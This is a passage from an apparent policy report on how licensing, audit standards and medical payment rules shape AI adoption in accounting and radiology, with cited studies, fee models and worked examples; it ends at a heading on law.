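Anyone may do bookkeeping, which means recording a business's transactions, matching them to its bank statements and closing the accounts each month. Tax preparation is nearly as open. People may prepare their own returns, and in the United States anyone may prepare other people's for money after getting an identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. Only a few states require more.

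An audit is an independent examination of a company's accounts that ends in a signed opinion on whether they are fair. American states reserve that opinion for firms of certified public accountants, who must pass an exam and meet education and experience requirements. Firms that audit listed companies must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the standards for those audits and inspects the work. Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has a similar role, and a named individual signs British audit opinions on the firm's behalf.

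| Work | Who may do it in the United States | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Anyone | Nobody |
| Tax return | The taxpayer, or a paid preparer with an IRS number | The taxpayer, and the paid preparer if there is one |
| Audit of a listed company | A licensed firm registered with the PCAOB | The audit firm |

Less audit work requires a licence than the table implies, because unqualified trainees do much of the checking under supervision. An AI system can take over a trainee's work without a change in licensing law, as long as the partner who signs has the evidence that audit standards require.

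### Pricing an audit

An audit firm usually estimates the hours each grade of staff will need, multiplies them by that grade's hourly rate and agrees a fee with the client before the work starts. It may charge extra if the client's records are late or disorganized. If an audit needs 100 partner hours at $600, 300 manager hours at $350 and 1,600 junior hours at $150, the estimate is $405,000.

If AI removes 400 of the junior hours, the estimate falls by $60,000, or 15%. If managers then spend 100 more hours checking the AI's work, that adds back $35,000, and the estimate falls by only 6%. A review requirement can therefore use up most of the saving, because managers cost more per hour than the juniors whose work the AI replaced.

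Once the firm has agreed the fee, it keeps whatever it saves that year, as a law firm does on a fixed fee. At the next negotiation, the client can ask for a lower estimate or invite other firms to bid.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, the PCAOB and the FRC forbid auditors from charging contingent fees, which depend on the result, because an auditor who earned more for a favourable opinion would have a reason to give one. The ban also rules out charging only for errors found, or taking a share of the money an audit recovers. Auditors can still charge a fixed price, so the ban blocks some new ways of selling AI audits without discouraging auditors from using AI. The PCAOB's staff plan to propose changes to its independence rules in early 2027, partly because the rules may duplicate the Commission's, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*.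 The Commission's ban would still apply if the PCAOB dropped its version.

### Who keeps the saving

In 2025 KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, pressed its own auditor to pass on the savings from AI. KPMG International, which coordinates the firm's national partnerships, threatened to replace the auditor, Grant Thornton UK, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for 2025, though KPMG would have paid in pounds.

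KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton, after several years in the job, knew them well enough to work faster. So AI may account for only part of the 14%. KPMG was an unusually strong negotiator, since it sells audits itself and knows roughly how long each step takes. Most clients can't judge how many hours a tool has saved.

Neither firm promised that other clients would get the same. Grant Thornton told reporters that its fees cover both people and technology and may change as those costs do. KPMG said that AI systems cost money to build and run, and predicted that they would mainly improve audit quality.

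Audit fees have generally kept rising. Ideagen Audit Analytics figures, also reported by The Irish Times, showed that average fees rose in every European country but one in the year before November 2025. Hood (2026), in *Audit*, also reported higher fees and fewer clients, with most of the money still going to the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Losing small clients can by itself raise the average fee, and the average does not show what each audit would have cost without AI. Still, a forecast that AI would make audits cheaper by 2026 would have been wrong on average.

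Clients are also demanding savings from the Big Four's consultants, according to The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026). Consulting needs no licence, so if consulting fees fall well before audit fees, that will be some evidence that audit rules protect fees.

Evidence from before generative AI covers a longer period. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues, in *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?* (2022), used more than 310,000 résumés to count the AI specialists at 36 large audit firms. Where AI hiring was one standard deviation higher, clients were 5% less likely to have to restate, or correct, their published accounts (a relative change, so a 10% risk would become 9.5%), and audit fees were 0.9% lower. The firms also employed 3.6% fewer accountants after three years and 7.1% fewer after four.

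If pay makes up half of a firm's costs, employing 7.1% fewer accountants lowers costs by about 3.5%, or four times the cut in fees. The firms seem to have kept most of the gain, though fees may have fallen further after the period Fedyk and colleagues measured. The results are correlations, and firms that hire AI specialists may also be changing in other ways, such as moving into consulting. They still count against the idea that requiring a human signature kept AI from replacing labour in audits. The law required a person to sign, but it set no minimum number of people to work on the audit.

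### What American standards require of software

The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) describe the existing rules, which require an auditor to collect enough relevant and reliable evidence before signing. Reliability depends on where the evidence came from and how well the company controls its data. The auditor may test all transactions, a representative sample, or particular ones the auditor selects.

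Software makes it possible to test every transaction, but this can add work. Suppose a company made 500,000 sales, and a program compares each one with an order, a delivery record and a payment. If 0.5% fail to match, the auditor has 2,500 exceptions to investigate. At ten minutes each, they would take more than 400 hours, whereas testing a sample of 60 sales at half an hour each would take 30. The full test gives stronger evidence, but it saves labour only if the auditor can explain the exceptions in groups or the AI can investigate them.

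The 2024 amendments set out what auditors should consider when they investigate items that software flags. They also require an auditor who uses one procedure for two purposes, such as finding risks and testing the figures, to achieve both. The changes apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to the PCAOB, so most auditors are using them for the first time on accounts for 2026.

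One new paragraph covers information that a company receives from outside, such as bank records, and passes to the auditor electronically. The auditor has to evaluate whether that information is reliable, partly because the company could have altered it. In July 2025, before the paragraph took effect, the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2025), which represents audit firms, complained that conversations with the regulator's staff had not made this duty clear enough. The regulator, the PCAOB (2025), published worked examples on 1 October, about ten weeks later. Doubts about a rule can delay the use of a tool that the rule permits, but here the regulator answered within one audit season.

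The PCAOB has been much slower on AI. It stated in 2024 that its amendments did not address matters specific to AI. Its research project on technology began in 2017 and was still open in November 2026. Its staff plan guidance on what it calls "super intelligence", covering use by auditors and by the companies they audit. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reported that Christina Ho, a board member, had warned that the PCAOB had fallen behind. Audits of private American companies follow standards from the Auditing Standards Board of the AICPA, the accountants' professional association. That board is also considering guidance on generative AI, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

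American auditors can already use AI, provided the evidence meets the ordinary standard, but an inspector may later decide that it did not. A cautious firm will therefore keep doing the old procedure alongside the new one, which adds to its costs instead of reducing them.

### What the British regulator found and allowed

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published in March, covers systems that write text and agents that carry out several steps towards a goal. In its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC said that no other audit regulator had issued such guidance and stressed that the human auditor always remains accountable.

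Auditors can be accountable for an AI's work without repeating all of it. The FRC leaves the amount of checking to professional judgement. Less may be enough if the firm has tested the tool thoroughly and trained its staff, but more may be needed if the output will itself serve as audit evidence. A new procedure can be less persuasive than the one it replaces, provided the firm doesn't overstate what it shows and the audit as a whole meets the standards. A tool that makes some errors may be the best choice if it lowers the overall risk of a wrong opinion more than the alternatives do.

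In one of the FRC's examples, a hypothetical firm builds a tool that summarises the minutes of a client's board meetings and points the auditor to the passages that matter. The tool cites the minutes for each statement, and the firm has tested it on clients of different sizes, but the firm still requires the auditor to read all the minutes. The FRC explains that a more complex system might in theory justify dropping that step, but that the firm doubted whether current models could be consistent enough.

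The obstacle in that example is the firm's limited confidence in its tool, not a legal ban on skipping the reading. Better models and tests could raise that confidence without a new standard, so a forecaster should expect checking to shrink unevenly, one procedure at a time.

Firms need records of how their tools perform before they can justify less checking, and in 2024 the largest firms lacked them. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC approve and monitor the automated tools they use to assess risks and gather evidence. All six tested their tools before use, though some had no written policy. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. Where firms counted users, they did so mostly to decide how many software licences to buy, and only one firm reported use against targets.

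The firms answered the regulator's questions in the spring and summer of 2024, when they used generative AI only for things like chatbots to help staff. Their monitoring has probably improved since, but at the time the firms themselves did not know how much difference their tools made, which explains why outside estimates of AI in audits are so poor. Separate guidance from the FRC, *AI in audit* (2025), requires auditors to document AI tools on the file for each audit but lets firms keep some of the technical information centrally. Inspectors could eventually use those files to see where AI did the work.

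Surveys suggest AI adoption is now common. In IT Brief UK's *Audit firms embed AI while tightening validation controls* (2026), 66% of more than 1,000 audit and accounting professionals said AI was part of their firm's strategy, in wide use in some functions, or in pilots. The figure combines firms that rely on AI with firms that are only trying it, and the survey's sponsor, Caseware, sells audit software.

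### AI in bookkeeping

Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie studied the least regulated of the three kinds of work in *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025). They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed records from 79 small and medium-sized firms. Accountants who used AI spent about 8.5% less of their time on routine data entry and used that time for tasks such as talking to clients and checking quality. Firms using AI closed their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers were about 12% more detailed, with transactions sorted into finer categories.

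The 7.5-day reduction in the time to close the monthly books is the best evidence of deployment. It lets a business act on its August results a week earlier. The accountants' working time fell much less. Much of a monthly close is spent waiting for documents and answers, and shortening the wait can bring the date forward without removing many hours of work.

Choi and Xie also found that AI users supported 55% more clients a week, but an accountant who spent all of the freed 8.5% of their time on more clients could serve only about 9% more. Accountants with many clients may have had more reason to adopt AI, or AI users may have had smaller clients. A forecaster should use the 8.5% to estimate labour savings and treat the 55% as a difference between AI users and non-users.

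The evidence on errors is less direct, because Choi and Xie treat the more detailed ledger as a sign of better reporting, and a detailed ledger can still have a payment in the wrong category. They also found that experienced accountants stepped in more selectively, when the AI rated its own confidence as low. This suggests that human checking still helped, although no law required it.

### Tax software

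Consumer tax software is a test case for automation that faces almost no legal barriers. TurboTax, the best-known American product, went on sale in the 1980s. The user answers questions, and the program chooses the forms and does the calculations. Its maker needed no licence because, legally, the taxpayer still prepared and signed the return.

In 2011 the IRS issued rules that would have made many human tax preparers pass a test and take yearly courses. A federal court struck the rules down in 2013, and an appeals court agreed in *Loving v. IRS* (2014), holding that Congress had never given the agency that power. Two months later, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported on undercover visits to 19 preparers. Only two calculated the correct refund. The sample is too small to estimate a national error rate, but software did not have to meet a high professional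 standard.

Tax software took decades to spread. Electronic filing, which requires software, began as an IRS pilot in 1986 and first accounted for more than half of individual returns in 2005. It now accounts for more than nine in ten. These figures include returns filed by paid preparers, who adopted software themselves and since 2012 have had to file electronically by law if they prepare more than ten returns a year.

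More US taxpayers pay a preparer than use software to do their own returns. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers within the IRS, reported in 2012 that about 59% of individuals paid a preparer and 30% used software themselves. IRS filing statistics for recent years show more than 40% using software and a little over half paying a preparer.

As tax software spread, the share of returns done by paid preparers rose from just under half in 1990 to about 60% in the mid-2000s, then slipped back. Because the number of returns also grew, paid preparers now handle roughly 80 million a year, up from about 55 million in 1990. The software mainly replaced manual preparation by people who already did their own taxes.

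Customers stayed with tax preparers partly because the tax code became more complicated. The growth of refundable credits brought in many low-income families who wanted their money quickly, and preparers offered them loans against their refunds. Many people also preferred to hand over their papers and have somebody else answer for the result. TurboTax users still had to gather the documents and understand the questions. A current AI system can do much of that, so a forecast based on the history of tax software would probably overstate how long AI will take.

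The length of the delay also depends heavily on the measure chosen. Software that helped whoever was preparing a tax return took about 20 years to reach half of returns, but software that replaced the paid preparer has not reached half after 40 years.

### Whether the order holds

Bookkeeping, tax preparation and audit only partly follow the order one would expect from the rules. Bookkeeping fits best, since small firms were closing their accounts faster within a few years of ChatGPT's release. Tax preparation should have come soon after, but paid preparers stayed in business for decades with almost no legal protection. Audit should have come last, but audit firms that invested in AI were employing fewer accountants before generative AI existed.

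A firm's size may affect how quickly it adopts AI as much as the law does. The largest audit firms can build their own tools and spread the cost over thousands of audits. Smaller firms may lack the money and technical knowledge and often rely on ready-made products, according to the FRC's *Research*. The FRC (2026) has started a research programme on these barriers and a sandbox where firms can try out AI tools with the regulator. All of these firms work under the same licensing rules, so licensing alone cannot explain any difference in speed between large and small firms.

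People are also cautious about AI errors in work that needs no licence. A company's own staff may prepare its annual report with any tool they like, but the FRC's *Corporate reporting remains human-led amid growing adoption of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that they too hold back from using AI in areas that need judgement. They cited trust, data quality, controls, and legal and reputational risk, and many said that investors value authenticity. Part of the caution in audits would therefore remain even if anyone were free to sign them. Auditors' exposure to lawsuits adds to that caution.

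Humans will probably still sign audits for a long time, but the hours of work behind the signature can fall much sooner, at a pace that depends on how much checking firms and inspectors think necessary. It is therefore a mistake to apply one licensing delay to all of accounting, or to a whole audit, as a forecast does when it keeps audit staffing flat until legislators change who may sign.

Comparing the same task inside and outside audit would measure that effect better than comparing bookkeeping with audit. Companies read their sales contracts to decide when to record revenue, and auditors read many of the same contracts to check that decision. If companies let AI do the first reading in 2027 and their auditors do so in 2030, the three-year gap would be a fair first estimate of the combined delay from audit rules and auditors' caution. Nobody has published such a comparison.

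## Paying doctors for each service

An audit firm that works faster keeps the saving until its client renegotiates the fee. An American radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans, also benefits when AI speeds up her reading, because the insurer pays the same amount however long she takes. But if AI reads the scan without her, she may lose the fee. Doctors paid this way therefore have a financial reason to welcome AI that speeds up their work and resist AI that does the work without them.

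### What the insurer pays for

Under fee-for-service, doctors bill insurers using a code for each service. The American Medical Association maintains the codes, and Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, sets a price for most of them. Medicare prices taking an X-ray separately from interpreting it. A doctor earns the interpretation fee by reading the image and writing a report, and Medicare generally pays for only one interpretation of an emergency-room X-ray.

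Software that sharpens an image or measures a tumour saves the doctor time without changing her fee. Software that writes the report by itself earns nothing from fee-for-service insurers until it has a billing code and a price, and insurers agree to pay for it. *Nuclear Medicine AI in Action* (2024) distinguishes the price from coverage, the likelihood that an insurer pays for a particular patient. A $100 test that insurers cover 40% of the time brings in $40 on average, while a $55 test that they cover 90% of the time brings in $49.50.

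### How better AI can turn support into opposition

Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik (2026), in *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*, built a model of how these payments affect doctors' attitudes to AI. For each case that switches to care using AI, the gain to the doctors and practices that bill for readings is

s(*q*) = B(*q*) − *θ*·x(*q*)

Here *q* is the AI's capability relative to the difficulty of a typical task. B is the savings the practice keeps when AI does parts of the work, and x is the number of paid readings per case that AI replaces. The margin *θ* is the fee for a reading minus the value of the doctor's time.

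In their example, scaled here to a fee of $100, a reading takes $50 of the doctor's time, so *θ* is $50. Help from AI saves the practice up to $25 a case. The difficulty of reports follows a normal distribution. AI can help with a report once *q* reaches the report's difficulty, but it can replace the doctor only when *q* is one standard deviation higher, because work that nobody checks has to be more accurate. If Φ(*q*) is the share of reports with difficulty below *q*, then, as a fraction of the fee,

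s(*q*) = 0.25Φ(*q*) − 0.5Φ(*q* − 1)

| Capability *q* | Reports AI can help with | Reports AI can replace | Savings kept | Margin lost | Gain per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 2% | $3.97 | $1.14 | $2.83 |
| −0.19 | 42% | 12% | $10.62 | $5.85 | $4.77 |
| 0 | 50% | 16% | $12.50 | $7.93 | $4.57 |
| 0.69 | 75% | 38% | $18.87 | $18.91 | –$0.04 |
| 1 | 84% | 50% | $21.03 | $25.00 | –$3.97 |
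| 2 | 98% | 84% | $24.43 | $42.07 | –$17.64 |

At first, each improvement lets AI help with many more reports while replacing few. The gain peaks at *q* = 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19, where a small further improvement adds as much in savings as it removes in fees. The gain then falls to zero near *q* = 0.69. Beyond that, the practice loses money on every case that switches, and the loss approaches $25 as AI becomes able to replace every reading.

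Doctors oppose AI only if the margin they eventually lose is larger than the savings they keep. If help from AI saved this practice $60 a case, the practice would support AI however capable the software became. Doctors also start to oppose a tool at a lower capability if it replaces more readings, so they will oppose one that reports normal X-rays sooner than one that takes measurements.

### How opposition affects coverage

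Doctors' preferences matter because doctors influence payers. Fooken and colleagues cite research showing that specialties closer to Medicare's fee-advisory committee obtain higher prices. In the model, a policymaker such as Medicare decides what share of cases to cover with AI by weighing the providers' gain against the value to patients. That value is the patients' health benefit minus what they pay through taxes and premiums.

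If the policymaker puts a weight *λ* on patients, coverage stops expanding when the next case would be worth −s(*q*)/*λ* to patients. With the example's *λ* of 0.75, that forgone benefit is about $5 at *q* = 1 and about $24 at *q* = 2. It grows because better AI costs the providers more.

Use of AI can fall as the AI improves. With the example's values, the share of cases covered drops from about 48% to 39% as *q* rises from 0.24 to 2.74, and then recovers. Over the same range, the share that would be best for patients rises from 46% to 54%. A forecast that ties use to test scores would miss the drop. At low capability, providers use the tool in more cases than is best for patients because they profit from it.

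These figures assume that an independent body decides how often a doctor must also read a case that AI has read. If the policymaker whom doctors influence also makes that decision, the review requirement rises because each extra reading earns the doctor a margin. In the example, it rises by one reading for every six AI cases. This gives the practice about $8.30 more per AI case and leaves patients about $5.60 worse off, even after counting the health benefit of the extra checks. In return, coverage does not fall below the best level for patients until *q* is about 1.01.

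From outside, a review requirement that pays doctors looks the same as one that protects patients, and a single rule may do both.

The incentive reverses if the insurer pays a fixed amount per patient. Another reading then brings no fee but still takes $50 of the doctor's time, so *θ* becomes −$50 and every reading that AI replaces adds to the practice's profit. Doctors have a financial reason to press for too few checks and no financial reason to oppose autonomous AI, meaning AI that works without a doctor's review.

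### The model's most doubtful assumptions

Fooken and colleagues present a theory with illustrative numbers and no new data. They also decline to attribute motives to real decisions.

The result depends heavily on *θ*, which depends on what else the doctor could do with her time. A radiologist with a backlog can fill the time she would have spent on a normal X-ray with another paid scan, so losing the X-ray costs her little. In the example, if her time is worth at least $75 a reading, the margin is no larger than the $25 saving and opposition never arises. Opposition should therefore be weak during a shortage of radiologists and stronger once it ends.

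The model also holds fees constant. But Medicare can cut the fee for a reading once AI makes it faster, and doctors who expect a cut have less reason to welcome even an assistive tool.

Another assumption is that the practice keeps the savings when AI replaces its report. If a hospital or another company keeps the money from cases that AI handles alone, and the doctors receive nothing, their opposition begins at *q* = 0.07 instead of 0.69. Many radiologists work in hospitals that own the software, so this version may describe them better.

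The conclusion that the loss to patients keeps growing also assumes that providers gain the same amount from every type of case. If better AI spreads quickly into harder cases, where it still needs a doctor's help, the loss can shrink.

### A fee for software that did not help

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether each one matters. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical device regulator, approved CAD in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare then began paying extra for it. Fooken and colleagues date this to 2001, while Lehman and colleagues date an increase in payment to 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using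 CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection (CAD) between 2003 and 2009 with 130,000 that they read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand women either way. They caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without. The study was not randomised, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about the result for the 107. Still, neither comparison shows a benefit from CAD, which cost more than $400 million a year.

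CAD also saved little labour, because a radiologist still read every image and had to dismiss the software's false marks. Lehman and colleagues calculated that, even on the most optimistic estimate of its accuracy, CAD would make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer it found.

In this report's terms, the fee led to adoption without deployment. The case fits the model's prediction that providers will overuse a weak tool when they are paid to use it. But the fee may not account for the whole rise, because clinics were also replacing film with digital mammography in those years, which made the software easier to use. Medicare raised the payment partly because low fees had left too few skilled radiologists reading mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*.

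### An eye examination without a doctor

People with diabetes need regular eye exams because the disease can damage the retina, and early treatment prevents most of the resulting blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic can photograph a patient's eyes, and the IDx-DR software reports whether the patient should see a specialist, without a doctor reviewing the images. In its main trial, with 900 patients, IDx-DR detected 87.2% of those with retinal disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

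The system had unusually broad support. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues, 2022) reports that the FDA authorised it in 2018 and the American Diabetes Association endorsed autonomous AI for this examination in 2020. The body that writes quality measures for health insurers counted the AI examination towards its targets. A billing code, 92229, followed in 2021, and Medicare set its first national price for an autonomous AI system.

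Yet between 2019 and 2023, fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had an AI eye examination, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*. The billing code didn't exist for part of that period, so current use may be higher. The manufacturer counts more than 1,000 clinics with the system, but that figure doesn't show how many patients each clinic examines.

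Doctors' opposition is an unlikely explanation, because the AI mainly reaches people who would otherwise go without an examination, so eye doctors lose few fees and gain referrals. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of those whose AI result was abnormal, 64% saw an eye doctor. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes IDx-DR, co-authored both this paper and the payment framework.

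The cost of starting may matter more. In an invented example, a clinic buys a $15,000 camera and an insurer pays $50 for each examination, of which $25 goes to the software company and $15 to staff time. The clinic keeps $10 per examination, so it needs 1,500 examinations to recover the cost of the camera. That would take five years for a clinic that examines 300 patients with diabetes once a year, and six months for one with 3,000 such patients. Forecasters who treat a new billing code as the start of widespread use will predict adoption by small clinics too early, even when the tool works and nobody opposes it.

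### The sedation machine that saved money for someone else

Patients having a colonoscopy often receive propofol, a strong sedative that an anaesthesia professional usually gives. Sedasys, a machine from Johnson & Johnson, delivered the drug and monitored the patient under the control of a nurse or the doctor doing the procedure. The FDA rejected it in 2010 over safety, then approved it in May 2013 for colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract in adults who were healthy or had only mild disease (FDA, 2013). Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in 2016.

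*The Sinking of Sedasys* (2024), published by AORN, the association of American operating-room nurses, explains how payment discouraged use of the machine. Insurers typically paid the facility a single bundled amount for the procedure, including sedation equipment and drugs. An anaesthesia professional who gave the propofol billed separately, at a cost of $600 to $2,000. With Sedasys, nobody could bill that separate fee, and the facility paid $150 to $200 per patient for the machine's supplies out of its bundled amount.

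For a facility doing 1,000 such procedures a year, this meant spending $150,000 to $200,000 more a year, plus up to $200,000 for the machine. Insurers would have saved at least $600,000 a year. If they had passed $300 per procedure to the facility, both would have come out ahead. A gastroenterologist at Loma Linda University, whose hospital had cut back its use of Sedasys, said more hospitals might use it if Medicare paid for sedation separately from the procedure.

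Anaesthesiologists also resisted. Their professional society called replacing human expertise dangerous, and dropped its opposition after Johnson & Johnson agreed to limit the machine to certain procedures, according to MIT Technology Review. This seems to fit the model, in which a profession that would lose fees obtains restrictions, but it also fits a sincere worry about safety. The FDA had already rejected the machine once over safety.

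Sedasys had other problems. Loma Linda found that it took longer to set up, and facilities worried about lawsuits. The FDA required an anaesthesia professional to be on call but did not make clear how close that person had to be. Johnson & Johnson was also restructuring its device business. But Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures and reported greater efficiency and happier patients. The machine could do the task, and facilities would have had an incentive to refuse it even if no anaesthesiologist had objected.

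### Where doctors earn salaries

Fooken and colleagues predict stronger opposition to autonomous AI where doctors earn a fee per reading than where they earn a salary. Denmark's public hospitals pay doctors by hours worked, so a radiologist there does not lose a fee when software does the reading.

In 2023, Danish researchers led by Plesner reported running a commercial tool on past chest X-rays from 1,529 patients to test how much of the work software could take over. The tool caught 99.1% of abnormal X-rays and could have reported 120 normal ones (8% of the total) by itself. The share was small because most of these hospital patients had abnormal X-rays, and because the tool had to leave most of the normal ones to a radiologist to miss so few abnormal ones. Even with no financial opposition, that version would have saved little labour. A newer tool might clear more, and outpatient clinics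 would benefit more because more of their X-rays are normal.

The region around Copenhagen brought AI into routine breast screening in 2021. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper from 2026, cites a comparison of women screened there before and after the change, in which radiologists' reading work fell by 34%, cancer detection rose by 17% and false positives fell by 32%. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it covers paid work that AI changed.

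Scotland's public programme for diabetic eye disease is a second example. Software replaced the first human grader and cut manual grading by more than 35%, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Corneal Confocal Microscopy*. A person reviews only the images that the software flags as suspect.

That review also notes that Scotland was the only part of the United Kingdom to do this. England's health service is also funded by taxes and would gain just as much from cheaper grading, yet its programme kept human graders. Removing the fee for each reading may make autonomous AI easier to introduce, but other obstacles can still hold it back.

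### Mammograms in 2026

The Swedish MASAI trial had already shown that AI could cut radiologists' readings by 44%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover cancers diagnosed in the two years after screening. There were 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group whose mammograms two radiologists read without AI. The difference, which news reports described as a 12% reduction, could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse, and it did. Screening also caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

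The ordinary screening that AI has to match misses about a quarter of breast cancers. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), Gommers said the results do not support replacing radiologists, who still read every scan.

European regulators went further in September 2026, when the Berlin company Vara received the first European clearance for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). At least one radiologist must still read all remaining mammograms. The clearance covers only organised screening and excludes women with symptoms. Vara says about 97% of screening mammograms turn out normal, so the potential saving is large. Its size depends on how many mammograms the software classes as clearly normal.

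In Vara's main study, radiologists in Germany's screening programme who worked alongside the AI found about 18% more cancers than those without it. Constantin points out that the study did not test leaving out the radiologist, so the direct evidence for doing that is weaker than the publicity suggests.

More than half of Germany's screening programme uses Vara's software, according to MedTech Dive, although Constantin found that the company's documents give inconsistent figures for its market share. So far, the software has mostly assisted radiologists. Its use without a radiologist will depend on each country's screening guidelines.

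Britain is running a trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether AI can replace the second of the two radiologists who read each mammogram (Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). Its health service could have relied on the Swedish results but chose to collect its own data, which will take years. British radiologists don't earn a fee per screening mammogram as American ones do, so this delay probably comes from doubts about whether results from one country apply in another.

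American clinics have no second reading to remove, so they have less to gain, and the FDA has not cleared AI to read mammograms alone, according to RT Medical. Recent American approvals are still for tools that assist radiologists. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth that detects and locates suspected abnormalities for a radiologist to assess (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026)).

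The main American radiology bodies told the FDA in 2020 that they supported assistive AI but opposed AI that interprets images without a doctor's confirmation, including software that only identifies normal scans. They argued that such software performed differently from site to site. The model predicts this position for a profession that earns fees per reading.

### Demand for radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon replace radiologists. The number of American radiologists has grown since then, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). Semafor attributes the growth to AI making radiologists more effective, which increased demand for them. Computer-aided detection (CAD) gives that explanation little support, because radiologists used it widely for years without becoming more accurate. Rising demand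 for scans would have increased the number of radiologists with or without AI.

High demand for imaging affects the forecast in two opposing ways. Radiologists worry less about losing readings because they have others to do, but hospitals become more eager to replace them. Radiologists have become more expensive as demand has risen, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system*. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that he would be ready to replace many radiologists with AI in some circumstances if the rules allowed it. A hospital that pays its radiologists keeps the savings when it needs fewer of them, so Katz's view fits the version of the model in which the hospital and its doctors have different interests.

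In April, Jack Brunner, the director of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful (AuntMinnie's *ARRS*). Both men work for large public hospital systems, so fee-for-service alone doesn't explain their disagreement. Brunner may be defending his profession, or he may know more about the work than Katz does.

### Other reasons for caution

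Software that does well at one hospital may do worse at another with different machines or patients. The MASAI trial used one type of mammography machine and one AI system, in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. Vara's monitoring system tracks changes in equipment and daily performance and can return a site to full reading by radiologists. The company's chief executive acknowledged that even the best model's performance can shift outside a study.

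Uneven performance would make health systems cautious however they pay doctors, which helps explain Britain's trial and England's slower use of retinal software. If payment also matters, the use of AI should differ between systems that pay doctors differently. The Danish and Scottish cases suggest that it does, but health systems that pay salaries also tend to run organised national screening programmes, which make it easier to test and install AI. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare hospitals that use the same software on similar patients but pay their radiologists differently. Fooken and colleagues have not done this.

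Like the doctors in the GPT-4 trial, radiologists are bad at combining AI's advice with their own judgement. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023), seeing an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. Lehman and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists were less likely to flag a visible growth if CAD had not marked it. These findings are a good reason to doubt that an assistive tool will be as accurate in use as it was in tests, but a poor argument for requiring a doctor to check an accurate autonomous tool. In the Swedish trial, the AI marked suspicious areas but also decided how many radiologists read each scan, which avoided part of the problem.

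### Estimating the delay from payment

The FDA approved CAD in 1998 and the diabetic eye examination in 2018, but clinics had no way to bill for either until about three years later, in 2001 and 2021. Three years is a reasonable first estimate of this delay for a new American tool that needs its own fee, though it rests on two cases. Adding all three years to the starting range of 5 to 15 years would count some of the delay twice, because the medical procedures behind that range also had to wait for insurers.

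Payment should cause almost no delay for assistive software that saves a doctor time on work she already bills for. If software saves the insurer money while the clinic bears the cost, as Sedasys did, the delay lasts until the insurer changes what it pays, even if the technology improves. The usual mistake in forecasting is to ask only whether a tool lowers the total cost of care, without identifying who receives the savings.

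The hardest case to forecast is AI that replaces readings American doctors already bill for in large numbers. The AI eye examination mostly reached patients who were not otherwise getting one, and doctors still did the readings when they used CAD, so neither shows how long replacement would take. A forecaster can start with the three-year wait for a fee, but should allow for a much later date if radiologists' opposition blocks the fee or coverage.

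## Who may practise law

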